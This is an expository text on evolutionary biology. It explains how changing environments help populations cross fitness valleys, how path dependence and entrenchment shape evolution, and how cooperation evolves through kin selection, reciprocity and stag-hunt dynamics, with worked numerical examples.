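The speed of change matters because a mutation needs time to arise and spread. If warm and cold alternated every generation in the two-gene example, Ab's numbers relative to ab would be multiplied by 0.95 and then by 1.05, a loss of 0.25% over the two generations. So ab would still be a peak, but the valley beside it would be only about 0.1% deep instead of 5%. The population of 10,000 would take about 130 million generations to cross it, which is about 20 times faster than in constant warmth but about 10,000 times slower than with one long cold season and one long warm one.

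If the seasons are very long, the population reaches the nearest peak early and stays there for the rest of the season. In the calculations by de Vos and colleagues, a population reached YQ:tggt fastest when the environment changed about as often as mutations arose. When it changed much more often, the effects of the two environments averaged out and the population remained trapped. The researchers assumed that each mutation spread or disappeared before the next one arose. They suggested that in large populations, where many mutants compete, the time a mutation takes to spread matters more than the time between mutations.

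A season too short for an intermediate to take over can still help a population tunnel through a valley. In *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment*, Esser and Kraut (2025) analysed large populations with rare mutations under a repeating cycle of conditions. They first considered a valley in which every intermediate is less fit than the resident type in all conditions. The changes make no dramatic difference in this case, and the crossing rate is roughly the average of the rates in the separate conditions. Timing still affects the final mutant, which may die out if it appears just before a bad period but may become numerous enough to survive if it appears at the start of a good one.

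They then allowed one intermediate to have what they called a pit stop, a part of the cycle in which it is fitter than the resident type despite being less fit on average. This speeds up the crossing considerably. Suppose Ab has a 5% advantage over ab for 100 generations and a 10% disadvantage for the next 100. It can't take over, because it loses more in the bad period than it gains in the good one. But an Ab mutant that arises at the start of the good period has, on average, about 130 living descendants when that period ends, and its lineage contains roughly 4,000 bacteria in total before it dies out.

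With a constant disadvantage of 2.5%, the average over the cycle, the lineage would contain only 40 bacteria. Each bacterium in the lineage is another chance to acquire B. Mutants that arise at less favourable times leave fewer descendants, but averaged over the cycle, the number of chances is still about 15 times higher than with the constant disadvantage. So an environment can help a population across a valley even if it never favours the intermediate type long enough for that type to replace the resident one. The same would be true if the intermediate were a disposition to help others that was advantageous only occasionally.

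### How different the environments are

When two environments are so similar that the same mutations help in both, a peak in one is also a peak in the other, and switching between them doesn't let a population leave it. At the opposite extreme, every mutation that helps in one environment does harm in the other, as when experimenters reverse the direction of selection. The population can then always leave its peak, but each period tends to undo the progress of the one before.

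De Vos and colleagues explored the range between these extremes with randomly generated landscapes. Alternation was more likely to open an uphill route to the target when a larger share of mutations had opposite effects in the two environments. Once that share reached one half, almost every landscape had such a route. The *lac* landscape, at 0.47, was close to this level.

But a route can exist without a population being likely to take it. Petak and colleagues measured where populations ended up and found that neither the overlap between the two target patterns nor the correlation between fitness on one target and fitness on the other predicted whether switching would raise the highest fitness. Two pairs of environments can be equally similar overall but differ in the fitness landscape around the genotype a population has when the season ends.

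Alternation can also preserve variety. *Have you tried turning it off and on again?* describes an experiment by Abdul-Rahman and colleagues with about 4,000 yeast mutants. A single mutant came to make up more than half of the population when either carbon or nitrogen was scarce throughout, but the most common mutant made up only 3% when the two shortages alternated. A more varied population has more starting points from which to climb when conditions change again. However, the experiment began with ready-made mutants, so it shows that alternation can maintain different types, not that any of them crossed a valley.

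The review warns that spending equal time in two environments may split a population into groups that specialise in one or the other, with no net progress towards the desired trait. It still recommends alternating environments in laboratory evolution, and suggests that a cautious experimenter could wait until improvement under constant selection has levelled off before alternating. By then, however, the population may be too far up its peak for a period of relaxed or reversed selection to move it off. Few experiments have compared different schedules, and the best one probably depends on the mutation rate and on how many mutations separate the peaks.

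## How far past steps fix later ones

In the example with warm and cold conditions, one cold season usually moved a population from ab to AB, where it stayed after the warmth returned. A population that had never been through the cold would still be at ab. Selection would keep the two populations different in the same conditions, and this lasting difference, which comes only from their pasts, is called path dependence.

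Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, take their definition of path dependence from the philosopher Eric Desjardins. A path-dependent system has several possible paths from its starting state and several possible outcomes, and the path it takes changes the probability of each outcome. Chance alone does not make a system path-dependent. If two populations climb the same single peak by collecting the same mutations in different orders, they differ by chance for a while but end up alike. If a mutation with no effect on anything else drifts to fixation in one of them, they differ for longer, but the difference doesn't affect what evolves next. In a constant environment, path dependence therefore requires epistasis, as *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out.

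The yeast described earlier are about the simplest case. They have two possible mutations that are each beneficial alone but harmful together. Luck determines which mutation spreads first, and selection then keeps the other out.

In 1989, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould famously asked whether evolution would produce a similar living world if we could rewind the "tape of life" and play it again. He thought it would not, because of what he called contingency. Blount and his co-authors point out that he used the word both for unpredictable results from identical starting points and for the dependence of a result on earlier events. Watching identical populations diverge shows only that results are unpredictable. To show that they depend on earlier events, an experimenter has to test whether an earlier step changed the odds of a later one.

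### Bacteria that evolved to use citrate

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over six to seven generations. The laboratory also freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. The medium contains a little glucose and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate. *E. coli* can digest citrate inside the cell but normally cannot take it in when oxygen is present, so most of the potential food went unused.

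Only one of the 12 populations has evolved the ability to use citrate, after about 31,500 generations. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, traces the ability to a duplication that put a copy of a citrate transporter gene under the control of a DNA switch that is active when oxygen is present. The first citrate users grew poorly on it. They made up about 0.5% of the population at generation 31,500, 19% at 32,500 and only 1.1% at 33,000. Further mutations then improved the ability, and the population grew several-fold.

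Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations. Citrate use might need one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any population. Or it might need a more ordinary mutation that worked only after an earlier one. They could test these explanations using the frozen samples. If the mutation was just rare, bacteria revived from any generation should be equally unlikely to evolve citrate use. If it depended on an earlier mutation, bacteria from later generations should evolve citrate use more often.

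The researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells descended from the ancestor, or among 9 trillion from 60 clones sampled in the first 15,000 generations. Clones from generation 20,000 onwards produced citrate users significantly more often, though still rarely, and their general mutation rate had not risen. This is stronger evidence that the trait depended on earlier changes than the fact that one population in 12 evolved it, which luck could easily explain.

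Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, asked why citrate use took so long to evolve, and found that the timing depended on both competition and the bacteria's own earlier mutations. Citrate use would have been slightly beneficial even in the ancestor, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were then much more beneficial, and bacteria with those mutations would have outcompeted any early citrate users. The population's adaptation to glucose then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations, some of which seem to have improved growth on acetate, a waste product of glucose, made it slightly beneficial again. By then large improvements on glucose had become rare, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to acquire the mutations that made the trait valuable.

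### The dispute over the citrate result

In 2016 Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich reported obtaining citrate users far more quickly than Lenski had, a case two of them restate in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025). When they gave *E. coli* citrate as its only source of carbon, mutants that could use it appeared within 12 to 100 generations, with the same kind of genetic change as in Lenski's population. In a medium with both glucose and citrate, citrate users appeared after one or two transfers when the researchers moved the bacteria to fresh medium weekly instead of daily. They think the trait took 15 years in Lenski's laboratory because the daily transfers favoured the intermediate mutants for only part of each cycle.

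They used a different strain, K-12. Lenski's strain, B, has a five-letter deletion in the gene *dcuS*, which keeps it from recovering a by-product that the cell must expel to take in citrate. Strain B therefore needs a second mutation to make full use of citrate. Minnich and Hovde think that all 12 populations would probably have evolved the trait rapidly if Lenski had started with K-12.

Defenders of the original result reply that these experiments changed the conditions that mattered. Blount, Lenski and Losos note that the new mutants appeared only under prolonged, intense selection for this one trait. That seems a fair, if limited, reply, because strong selection for citrate use removes the competition over glucose that, according to Leon, kept the trait out for so long.

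Minnich and Hovde also put the combined probability of the two mutations at about 1 in 10^14 and argue that the experiment had enough cells to make the result unsurprising without any preparation. Blount's figures imply about 3 × 10^13 cells in all 12 populations by generation 33,000, so a single success would not be very surprising. But the calculation doesn't explain why later samples did better than earlier ones in the replays. And if the trait needs two mutations that can occur at different times, a lineage that already has one is more likely to evolve the trait than a lineage with neither, which is path dependence on a small scale.

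The deletion in strain B is also an accident of history. It may explain much of the difference between the two laboratories, but it can't explain why one of Lenski's populations differed from the other 11, because all 12 inherited it. The faster experiments show that *E. coli* doesn't always need a long and improbable preparation to use citrate, but they don't overturn the replays, which tested one strain under one routine.

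### A first mutation that excludes a better one

The citrate case involves many mutations, and researchers are still working out which of them mattered. *Initial Mutations Direct Alternative Pathways of Protein Evolution* (Salverda, Dellus and colleagues, 2011) isolated the effect of a single first step in the evolution of the resistance enzyme TEM-1. The team put 12 copies of the enzyme's gene through three rounds of random mutation and selection on cefotaxime. After each round they kept one variant from the highest dose at which bacteria still grew.

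Seven of the 12 lines acquired the same three mutations, always with G238S in the first round and E104K in the second. All three are among the five mutations that Weinreich and colleagues had combined, although this search allowed changes anywhere in the enzyme. The five lines that lacked one or more of the three ended with lower resistance. Two of those five had started without G238S, one with R164S instead and the other with A237T. Each of these mutations raises resistance by itself but combines badly with G238S.

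To test whether the first mutation had caused the difference, the team started five new lines from a gene with R164S and five from a gene with A237T. None of the ten acquired G238S, and despite their head start they ended with significantly lower resistance than the earlier lines that had it. The R164S lines ended lower even though they accumulated more mutations than those earlier lines, an average of 7.2 compared with 4.7.

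The researchers then built genes with both mutations from a clashing pair. All five lines that began with R164S and G238S together eventually lost R164S, four of them in the first round. An R164S line could therefore reach the better route by gaining G238S and then losing R164S, but it would have to pass through the inferior double mutant, and none did. The clash between A237T and G238S was milder. Only one of five lines lost A237T, and it ended with the highest resistance of the five.

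The experiment ran for only three rounds, and keeping one variant per round made it harder to cross a fitness valley than it would be in a large population. It therefore can't show that the inferior lines were permanently stuck. But the researchers chose the first mutation themselves and saw the later ones change, so the experiment does show that the first mutation caused those changes.

### How a step becomes costly to undo

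A mutation that is easy to reverse at first can become very hard to reverse as other mutations that depend on it accumulate. Biologists call this entrenchment. Suppose a mutation from a to A has no effect on fitness and spreads by chance to every member of a population of 100. A mutation back to a would then also be neutral, with a 1 in 100 chance of taking over. Next, a mutation from b to B spreads, which raises fitness to 1.05 with A but lowers it to 0.95 with a. Reversing A would now reduce fitness from 1.05 to 0.95, and by Kimura's formula the chance that such a reversal takes over is about one in a billion. Each further mutation that relies on A can increase the fitness lost by reversing it.

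The best-known example from natural evolution is the glucocorticoid receptor, a protein through which vertebrates respond to the stress hormone cortisol. *Mechanisms for the Evolution of a Derived Function* (Carroll, Ortlund and Thornton, 2011) traces it and a sister receptor to a single gene that was duplicated roughly 450 million years ago. The sister receptor largely kept the old functions, while the glucocorticoid receptor became less sensitive to hormones and more selective about them. Biologists can infer the sequences of the ancestral proteins from living species, then rebuild the proteins and test them.

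Such tests show that earlier mutations affected both the receptor's change of function and its ability to change back. *Assessing constraints on the path of regulatory sequence evolution* describes work by Ortlund and colleagues, who found that stabilising mutations had to come first, because the mutations that changed the receptor's function would otherwise have made it too unstable. In 2009 Bridgham, Ortlund and Thornton tested whether the change could be reversed. After the change of function, five more mutations had refined the new form and destabilised parts of the protein that the old form needed. When the researchers reversed the mutations that had changed the function but left these five in place, the receptor stopped working. Reversing the five first did not improve the old function, so selection for that function would not have favoured it.

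This rules out a direct return by selection, but a protein may recover an old function in some other way. In *Reverse evolution leads to genotypic incompatibility despite functional and active site convergence* (2015), researchers evolved an enzyme towards a new chemical reaction and then selected it for the original one. The enzyme regained its original function with a different sequence. One early mutation had reduced the original activity when it arose, so undoing it would have helped at the time. By the end of selection for the new reaction, undoing it was harmful. Some of the mutations that restored the original function would have been neutral or harmful in the original enzyme, but one of them increased activity 6.4-fold in the evolved enzyme.

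In the same experiment, reversing a few mutations would have been useless or harmful when they arose, but became beneficial after later changes. So later mutations don't always lock earlier ones in. The general pattern seems to be that a mutation's effect changes as others accumulate. *Epistasis and evolution*, a 2023 review, describes this over 700 million years in the part of steroid hormone receptors that binds to DNA. The harm caused by removing a feature today may therefore reveal little about why it evolved.

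### When conditions return but the population does not

Even without entrenchment, restoring an environment may also fail to restore the population. Suppose bacteria are exposed to an antibiotic whose dose slowly rises and then slowly falls. Without the drug, each of two mutations reduces fitness by 0.05. Relative to the strain with neither mutation (ab), each unit of the drug raises the fitness of a single mutant by 0.01 and that of the double mutant by 0.03.

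| Dose | ab | Ab or aB | AB | Peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | ab |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | ab |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | ab and AB |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.02 | ab and AB |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.08 | AB |

As the dose rises, the population stays at ab until the dose passes 5. A single mutant then becomes fitter than ab, and the population climbs to AB. As the dose falls, AB remains a peak until the dose drops below 2.5. At the same dose of 3, the population is therefore at ab on the way up and at AB on the way down. Physicists call this hysteresis, as when iron stays magnetised after the magnet is removed.

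Das, Krug and Mungan (2022) studied a larger model of this kind, in which mutations that help at high doses of an antibiotic reduce fitness at low ones. As the dose slowly rose and fell, the simulated bacteria went through hysteresis loops, so their genotypes depended on earlier doses as well as the current one. In the small example, removing the drug completely returns the population to ab. It would not do so if AB were still a peak at a dose of zero, or if the bacteria had meanwhile acquired a third mutation that depended on A and B.

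How often hysteresis happens in nature is uncertain, because biologists rarely know both the past environments and the fitness of the alternatives.

### What repeats and what does not

Similar environments often produce similar organisms, which would seldom happen if history always had this much influence. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist and Gould's best-known opponent on this question, collects examples of convergence, the independent evolution of similar features. For example, the rotating tails that many microbes use to swim evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, another major group of single-celled organisms. He argues that convergence happens because few forms work well, and evolution can reach them by many routes.

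Apart from citrate, Lenski's experiment mostly supports him. All 12 populations became much fitter, grew faster and evolved larger cells. Many of the same genes mutated repeatedly, but rarely at the same DNA letter. Blount, Lenski and Losos found a similar pattern in 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. Replicate populations usually gained similar amounts of fitness, but they differed more in the traits behind it and most in their mutations. Blount and his colleagues chose the studies for their variety and did no formal statistical analysis, so the survey can't show how often evolution repeats itself. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports a similar pattern in a 2013 virus experiment, where past evolution affected the viruses' genes but not their observable traits.

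Selection can erase the effects of different histories. Travisano and colleagues took bacteria from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and moved them to maltose, another sugar. Their fitness on maltose varied greatly at first, since nothing had selected for it, but became much more similar within 1,000 generations. This is probably because beneficial mutations tend to help less in organisms that are already fit. *Meeting Report on Experimental Approaches to Evolution and Ecology* describes yeast experiments by Sergey Kryazhimskiy in which the fitter founders improved more slowly for this reason, so the less fit ones caught up. Fitness changed predictably even though the mutations were largely random.

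Populations that are equally fit in one environment can differ in ways that matter later. After 2,000 generations on glucose, Lenski's populations varied about a hundred times more in how their fitness had changed on maltose and lactose than in how it had changed on glucose. *Cryptic phenotypic variation emerges rapidly during the adaptive evolution of a carbapenemase* (Dabos, Nedjari and Couce, 2025) concerns the same problem in an antibiotic resistance enzyme, where different mutational paths can give similar results under the main selection but leave hidden differences. Someone who measured only the selected trait would conclude that history had made no difference, and might not expect the differences that appear when conditions change.

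Populations can evolve alike even when history influences their evolution, because path dependence makes outcomes diverge only if populations take different early steps. In Salverda's experiment, seven lines acquired the same mutations in much the same order because each step affected which mutations helped next. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) reports that populations of starved bacteria also evolved very much alike, even though many mutations were adaptive only after particular earlier ones.

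In nature, convergence is more common among close relatives, which share many of the genes and developmental patterns that new traits build on. Distant relatives more often reach the same function by different means. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both feed on grubs inside wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and long tongues, while the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long, thin finger. Whether this counts as convergence depends on whether we compare function or anatomy, and some of the disagreement between Gould and Conway Morris comes from that choice.

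The rest is harder to settle, because lists of convergent traits leave out the cases where a trait failed to evolve. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, but nobody knows how many other predators faced similar conditions and never evolved them. Blount, Lenski and Losos counter these lists with a list of forms that evolved only once, including elephants, chameleons, the platypus and hominins, the group to which humans belong. A single case gives very little basis for estimating how probable a distinctively human trait was.

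## When helping others carries no net fitness cost

A mutation that makes an animal share its food leaves the animal with less to eat. It is a step into a fitness valley only if the animal, counting what it gets back, does worse than it would have by keeping the food.

West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, define costs and benefits by their effect on an individual's lifetime number of offspring. They call behaviour altruism only if it lowers the actor's lifetime reproduction and raises someone else's, and mutual benefit if it raises both. Motives don't matter in this usage, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* points out, so even an insect with no intentions may be an altruist. A person who helps out of pure kindness is not an altruist in the biological sense if they have more children as a result.

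### Four ways to count the cost

West and his co-authors give an example with two individuals, which can be illustrated with numbers. Both start with a fitness of 1.00. One gives up 0.10 to do work that produces 0.30, and the two share that 0.30 equally. The helper ends up with 1.05 and its idle partner with 1.15.

Helping initially lowers the helper's fitness by 0.10, but its share of what the work produces leaves it with a net gain of 0.05. Some writers would still call this altruistic, because the helper does worse than its partner. Whether helping spreads, however, depends on how helpers do compared with non-helpers across the population. When helpers are rare, nearly every non-helper has a partner that doesn't help either, and so has a fitness of 1.00. A helper has 1.05, so the mutation spreads even though each rare helper is less fit than its partner. If the work produced only 0.15,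 the helper would end up with 0.975, and helping would carry a net fitness cost.

The population's mean fitness rises from 1.00 to 1.20 here as helping spreads, but in other cases it can fall even while selection favours every change. We can see these changes only if we measure fitness in absolute numbers of offspring, because fitness relative to the mean always averages 1.

Comparisons of fitness can also go wrong if they cover different periods. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022) discusses experiments in which groups of bacteria evolved to do better while the cells in them seemed to do worse. The experimenters followed the groups through a whole life cycle but the cells through only part of one. Bourrat and colleagues argue that this mismatch produced the cells' apparent sacrifice. In their analysis, once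 the mix of group sizes is stable, the fitness of cells and groups must agree when measured over the same period.

### How helping can pay

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when a gene for helping relatives can spread. His condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and r is their genetic relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more, rb is 1.5, which is greater than c, so the gene for helping spreads.

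In this case the helper itself has fewer offspring overall, and West and colleagues would call it an altruist. But if it carries a rare gene for helping, its sister has an even chance of carrying the gene too. Carriers receive help as well as give it, and averaged over all of them, the gene adds half an offspring per act. A fitness landscape records the average success of a genotype, so the step to helping leads uphill. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* reports that these birds satisfy Hamilton's rule even though helpers survive less well.

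Unrelated individuals can gain by reciprocity, in which each helps a partner who helps in return. Suppose each act costs the helper c and gives the partner b, and after every meeting there is a probability w that the two will meet again. If both keep helping as long as the other does, each gains b − c per meeting. An individual that stops helping gets b once and then nothing. Helping is the better choice if

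wb > c

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the chance of another meeting must be more than one in three for reciprocity to persist once it is common. This condition doesn't explain how reciprocity starts, because the first reciprocators mostly meet partners who never help, and they bear that cost each time. West and colleagues add that some biologists doubt that reciprocity is important outside humans, because the conditions are so restrictive.

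Through partner choice, a helper can benefit even if the recipient returns nothing. If onlookers prefer generous partners, an act that lowers the helper's fitness by 1 unit may bring it a partnership worth 2 units more than the one it would otherwise have found. This benefit depends on having several possible partners and some way to tell which individuals are generous.

An individual may also help others as a by-product of something it would do anyway. West and colleagues give the example of an elephant whose dung feeds beetles. They don't call this cooperation, since the benefit to the beetles is not why elephants produce dung. But they would call it cooperation if one species of bacteria evolved to release more of its waste because a second species fed on it and gave back something useful.

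### A stag hunt as a landscape with two peaks

Helping often raises the helper's fitness only if enough others help too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Suppose animals pair up at random, and fitness rises in proportion to food. Two animals that hunt together get 4 units of food each. An animal that tries to hunt while its partner forages gets 0, and a forager gets 3 whatever its partner does.

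If p is the share of helpers in the population, a helper gets 4p on average and a forager gets 3, so helpers do better only when p is above 75%. Above that share, selection spreads them through the whole population; below it, selection removes them. There are two peaks, one where everyone forages and a higher one where everyone helps hunt. Unlike in the two-gene example, a helper's fitness depends on how common helpers are, so a helper is in a valley among foragers but on a peak among other helpers.

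A change of environment can move the threshold, which is the payoff from foraging divided by the payoff from hunting together.

| Conditions | Hunting together | Foraging alone | Helpers do better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Scarcity affects foraging only | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Scarcity affects both | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Scarcity affects hunting most | 1.25 | 1 | 80% |

When scarcity cuts solitary foraging to 1 and leaves hunting at 4, the threshold falls to 25%. This is still too high for a single helper in a large population that pairs at random. But helpers may meet one another more often than by chance, for example because they hunt with relatives. If a rare helper has a probability r of meeting another helper, it gets 4r on average, compared with 1 for a forager, so helpers can invade if r is more than a quarter. Helpers that always hunt with full siblings have an r of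 about a half, so they would succeed under scarcity but not in times of plenty, when r must exceed three-quarters.

Helping also gets started more easily in small groups. If ten individuals pair up at random, helpers do better than foragers once there are four of them, whereas in times of plenty there must be eight. Drift is far more likely to produce four helpers than eight.

Helping can become the better choice even when everyone is worse off than before. When scarcity affects both activities, each member of a population that switches from foraging to hunting gets 2 units, less than the 3 they got from foraging in times of plenty. Selection favours helping because foraging now yields even less. But hardship has no general tendency to promote helping. In the last row of the table, scarcity makes helping harder to establish because it reduces the yield of hunting more than that of foraging.

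Once everyone hunts, helping can outlast the scarcity that established it. When plenty returns, a mutant that forages alone gets 3 and the hunters around it get 4, so the population stays on the hunting peak, which makes the outcome path dependent.

Comparing payoffs directly is a clearer way to analyze a stag hunt than applying Hamilton's rule. Hamilton's original derivation assumed that costs and benefits simply add up, as Okasha and Martens (2016) point out in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*. In a stag hunt they don't, because the payoff from hunting depends on what the partner does. If foraging yields 1 and hunting together yields 4, an animal that hunts instead of foraging loses 1 unit if its partner forages and gains 3 if its partner hunts. Biologists can make the rule exact by defining b and c as statistical averages over the population. According to *The inclusive fitness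 controversy*, the rule then covers every case of natural selection, even between unrelated individuals, but what it explains is open to debate. Okasha and Martens also found that the statistical cost does not match the cost a hypothetical experiment would measure.

### When selection lowers mean fitness

On a fixed landscape, selection among individuals that reproduce without mating raises the population's mean fitness, because fitter types become more common while each individual's fitness stays the same. Selection can lower the mean when fitness depends on what others do. In the stag hunt with plentiful food, a population with 70% helpers has a mean payoff of 2.86. Foragers do slightly better than helpers, so the share of helpers falls, and when it reaches 40% the mean payoff is down to 2.44. The mean rises to 3 only when everyone forages.

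In other cases there is no recovery. Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, begin with the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and shared interests. A cooperator gets 3 from meeting another cooperator and 0 from meeting a defector, an individual that doesn't cooperate. A defector gets 5 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector. If x is the share of cooperators, then

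average payoff of a cooperator = 3x

average payoff of a defector = 1 + 4x

mean payoff of the population = 1 + 3x − x²

A defector always does better than a cooperator, by 1 + x, so defecting benefits the individual. But as defectors take over, the mean falls continuously from 3 to 1, leaving the whole population worse off.

The same thing happens in a tragedy of the commons, in which individuals overuse a shared resource for their own benefit. Suppose ten animals share a pasture, and each can eat an extra unit of grass, which reduces later growth by 2 units. An animal that does this gains 1 unit and bears only a tenth of the loss, 0.2, for a net gain of 0.8. If all ten do it, each gains 1 and loses 2, for a net loss of 1.

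This kind of descent differs from crossing a fitness valley because it may not lead to anything better. Dawkins's claim that species can't get worse as a prelude to getting better is about crossing valleys. It doesn't rule out selection making a species permanently worse off.

Selection between groups is a weak safeguard against animals ruining their pasture unless the groups are almost closed. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed an explanation of this kind, in which overgrazing groups die out and more restrained groups replace them. West and colleagues recount that theorists then found it would work only under very restrictive conditions. In John Maynard Smith's analysis, it failed if more than one member per group managed to move away and reproduce elsewhere. Field studies also found that animals reproduced at the rate that maximised their own lifetime success.

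### Behaviour that changes the environment

A ruined pasture may also change which behaviour pays. Weitz and colleagues modelled this by letting the environment vary from fully depleted (n = 0) to fully replenished (n = 1). In the replenished environment, the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma above. In the depleted one they are reversed, so that cooperation pays better whatever others do. Cooperators improve the environment and defectors degrade it. If one cooperator improves the environment twice as fast as one defector degrades it, the equations are

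ε × dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(3x − 1)

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the share of cooperators changes, and dn/dt is the rate at which the state of the environment changes. When ε is small, behaviour changes quickly compared with the environment. Cooperators become more common whenever n is below one half, and the environment improves whenever more than a third of the population cooperates.

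Cooperators spread in a depleted environment and restore it. Once it has recovered past the halfway point, defectors do better, take over and degrade it until cooperators have the advantage again. With these symmetrical payoffs, this cycle repeats indefinitely. With other payoffs, the swings either grow, so that the population spends longer and longer near each extreme, or shrink until cooperators and defectors coexist in a moderately good environment. The outcome depends on the size of the payoffs but not on how quickly the environment responds. The swings tend to shrink if cooperators gain a lot in a depleted environment when most others are defecting.

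If defection pays best in every state of the environment, everyone ends up defecting and the environment ends up depleted. Cooperation also collapses if the depleted environment is a stag hunt, where cooperating pays only when enough others cooperate. A population that starts in this environment with many cooperators will restore it, but defectors then take over and degrade it. By the time it is depleted again, there are too few cooperators to restart the recovery.

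In the earlier stag hunt, a period of scarcity established helping for good because hunting together still yielded more than foraging alone after plenty returned. In the model by Weitz and colleagues, by contrast, defection has the highest payoff whenever the environment is fully replenished, so cooperators create the conditions that remove them. Whether scarcity can lead to lasting cooperation therefore depends on the payoffs after it ends as well as during it.

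In this model, only cooperators can restore the environment, whereas a fish stock can regrow by itself. Later work by Tilman and colleagues, described in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026), also covers environments that renew themselves, decay or have tipping points.

Individuals in these models do not remember earlier meetings. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues, 2018) combined a changing environment with reciprocity. In its main example, two partners play one of two games. Helping always costs c, but it gives the partner a benefit of b1 in the better game and a smaller benefit, b2, in the worse one. The partners play the better game only if both helped in the previous round.

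Hilbe and colleagues focused on a simple strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, in which an individual helps if both partners did the same thing in the previous round. If two such partners are helping each other, we can follow what happens when one of them defects once. In that round the defector receives b1 and pays nothing. In the next, neither helps, because their last actions differed. In the one after that, both help again, but they are now in the worse game, so each gets b2 − c. After this they return to the better game. Over the three rounds the defector gets b1 + b2 − c, and if it had kept helping it would have had 3(b1 − c). Continuing to help is at least as good if

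2b1 − b2 ≥ 2c

In an ordinary repeated game with a single benefit b, the condition is b ≥ 2c. Suppose c is 1, b1 is 1.8 and b2 is 1.2. Neither game would support this strategy by itself, since both benefits are below 2. With the feedback, steady helping earns 2.4 over three rounds, while defecting once earns only 2.0. The defector loses some help from its partner and also moves both players into the game with the lower benefit.

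The researchers simulated populations of 100 in which individuals copied successful strategies and sometimes tried random ones. For reasonable payoffs, cooperation became nearly universal even when neither game alone produced much of it. They tested eight simple rules for moving between the games, and cooperation evolved only under the two in which mutual helping led to the better game and mutual defection to the worse one. They also confirmed that, without repeated meetings, feedback between behavior and environment cannot sustain cooperation if cooperators do worse than defectors in every environment.

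### Sharing can flatten other valleys

Helping also affects selection on genes unrelated to helping. Obolski, Lewin-Epstein and colleagues (2017), in *With a little help from my friends*, modelled groups whose members put part of their resources into a common pool, which grows and is then divided equally. Relative to what they put in, less fit members get more out than fitter ones, so sharing reduces the differences between them.

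In one set of the researchers' simulations, individuals contributed 60% of their resources, the pool grew by 20%, and groups had ten members. Under their formula for a fully mixed population, this sharing reduces a 5% disadvantage for the single mutants Ab and aB to about 2.1%. Those mutants survive longer and so have more chances to produce AB. But sharing also reduces AB's advantage by the same proportion, from 10% to about 4.2% in the two-gene example, so a new AB mutant is less likely to spread.

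These effects cancel in the earlier tunnelling formula for populations that reproduce without mating, because the rate depends on AB's advantage divided by Ab's disadvantage. Obolski and colleagues modelled a population that mates. If sharing doubles the numbers of both Ab and aB, matings between them become about four times as common, and some of these matings produce AB. In their model, sharing sped up the crossing when selection was strong and recombination was low. An intermediate level of sharing worked best, because if members pooled everything, they would all have the same fitness and AB would have no advantage within its group.

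Sharing doesn't always help a population cross the valley. With sharing, AB has an advantage of only 4.2%, so it can spread only if recombination breaks up the pair in fewer than about 4% of its offspring, compared with 9% without sharing. In some conditions, only populations that didn't share could cross by selection. The researchers also assumed that sharing was either already universal or would never evolve. A future crossing can't explain why sharing evolved, because it gives no advantage to the first animals that share.

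### When the returns stop

Helping that spreads only because it raises the helper's fitness often disappears when it stops doing so. If food became so plentiful that a forager in the stag hunt got 5 units, foragers would do better than helpers however common helpers were, and selection would remove helping. Selection would also remove reciprocity if partners moved on so often that wb fell below c.

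But the conditions that sustain helping can be much less strict than those that start it, as when the hunters kept hunting after plenty returned. West and colleagues give an example from nature: eusocial species, such as ants and honeybees, whose workers raise the queen's offspring instead of their own. Eusociality evolves less easily if queens mate with several males, because the workers are then less closely related to the young they raise. Yet once a species is eusocial, its queens can evolve to mate with several males, and the workers keep helping.

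Other traits may also come to depend on helping. If animals that always hunted in pairs lost the skills to forage alone, a mutant that left the hunt would get less than 3 units. Helping would then be harder to reverse, just as later mutations in the glucocorticoid receptor made its old function harder to restore.

The benefits of some help also outlast the act. Brown and Taddei (2007), in *The Durability of Public Goods Changes the Dynamics and Nature of Social Dilemmas*, modelled shared resources that persist in the environment, so that payoffs depend on past as well as present cooperators. Durability changed the share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread in stag hunts, and it let cooperation increase temporarily even in a prisoner's dilemma. But individuals who don't help can also use a lasting resource, so durability may only delay the decline of cooperation.

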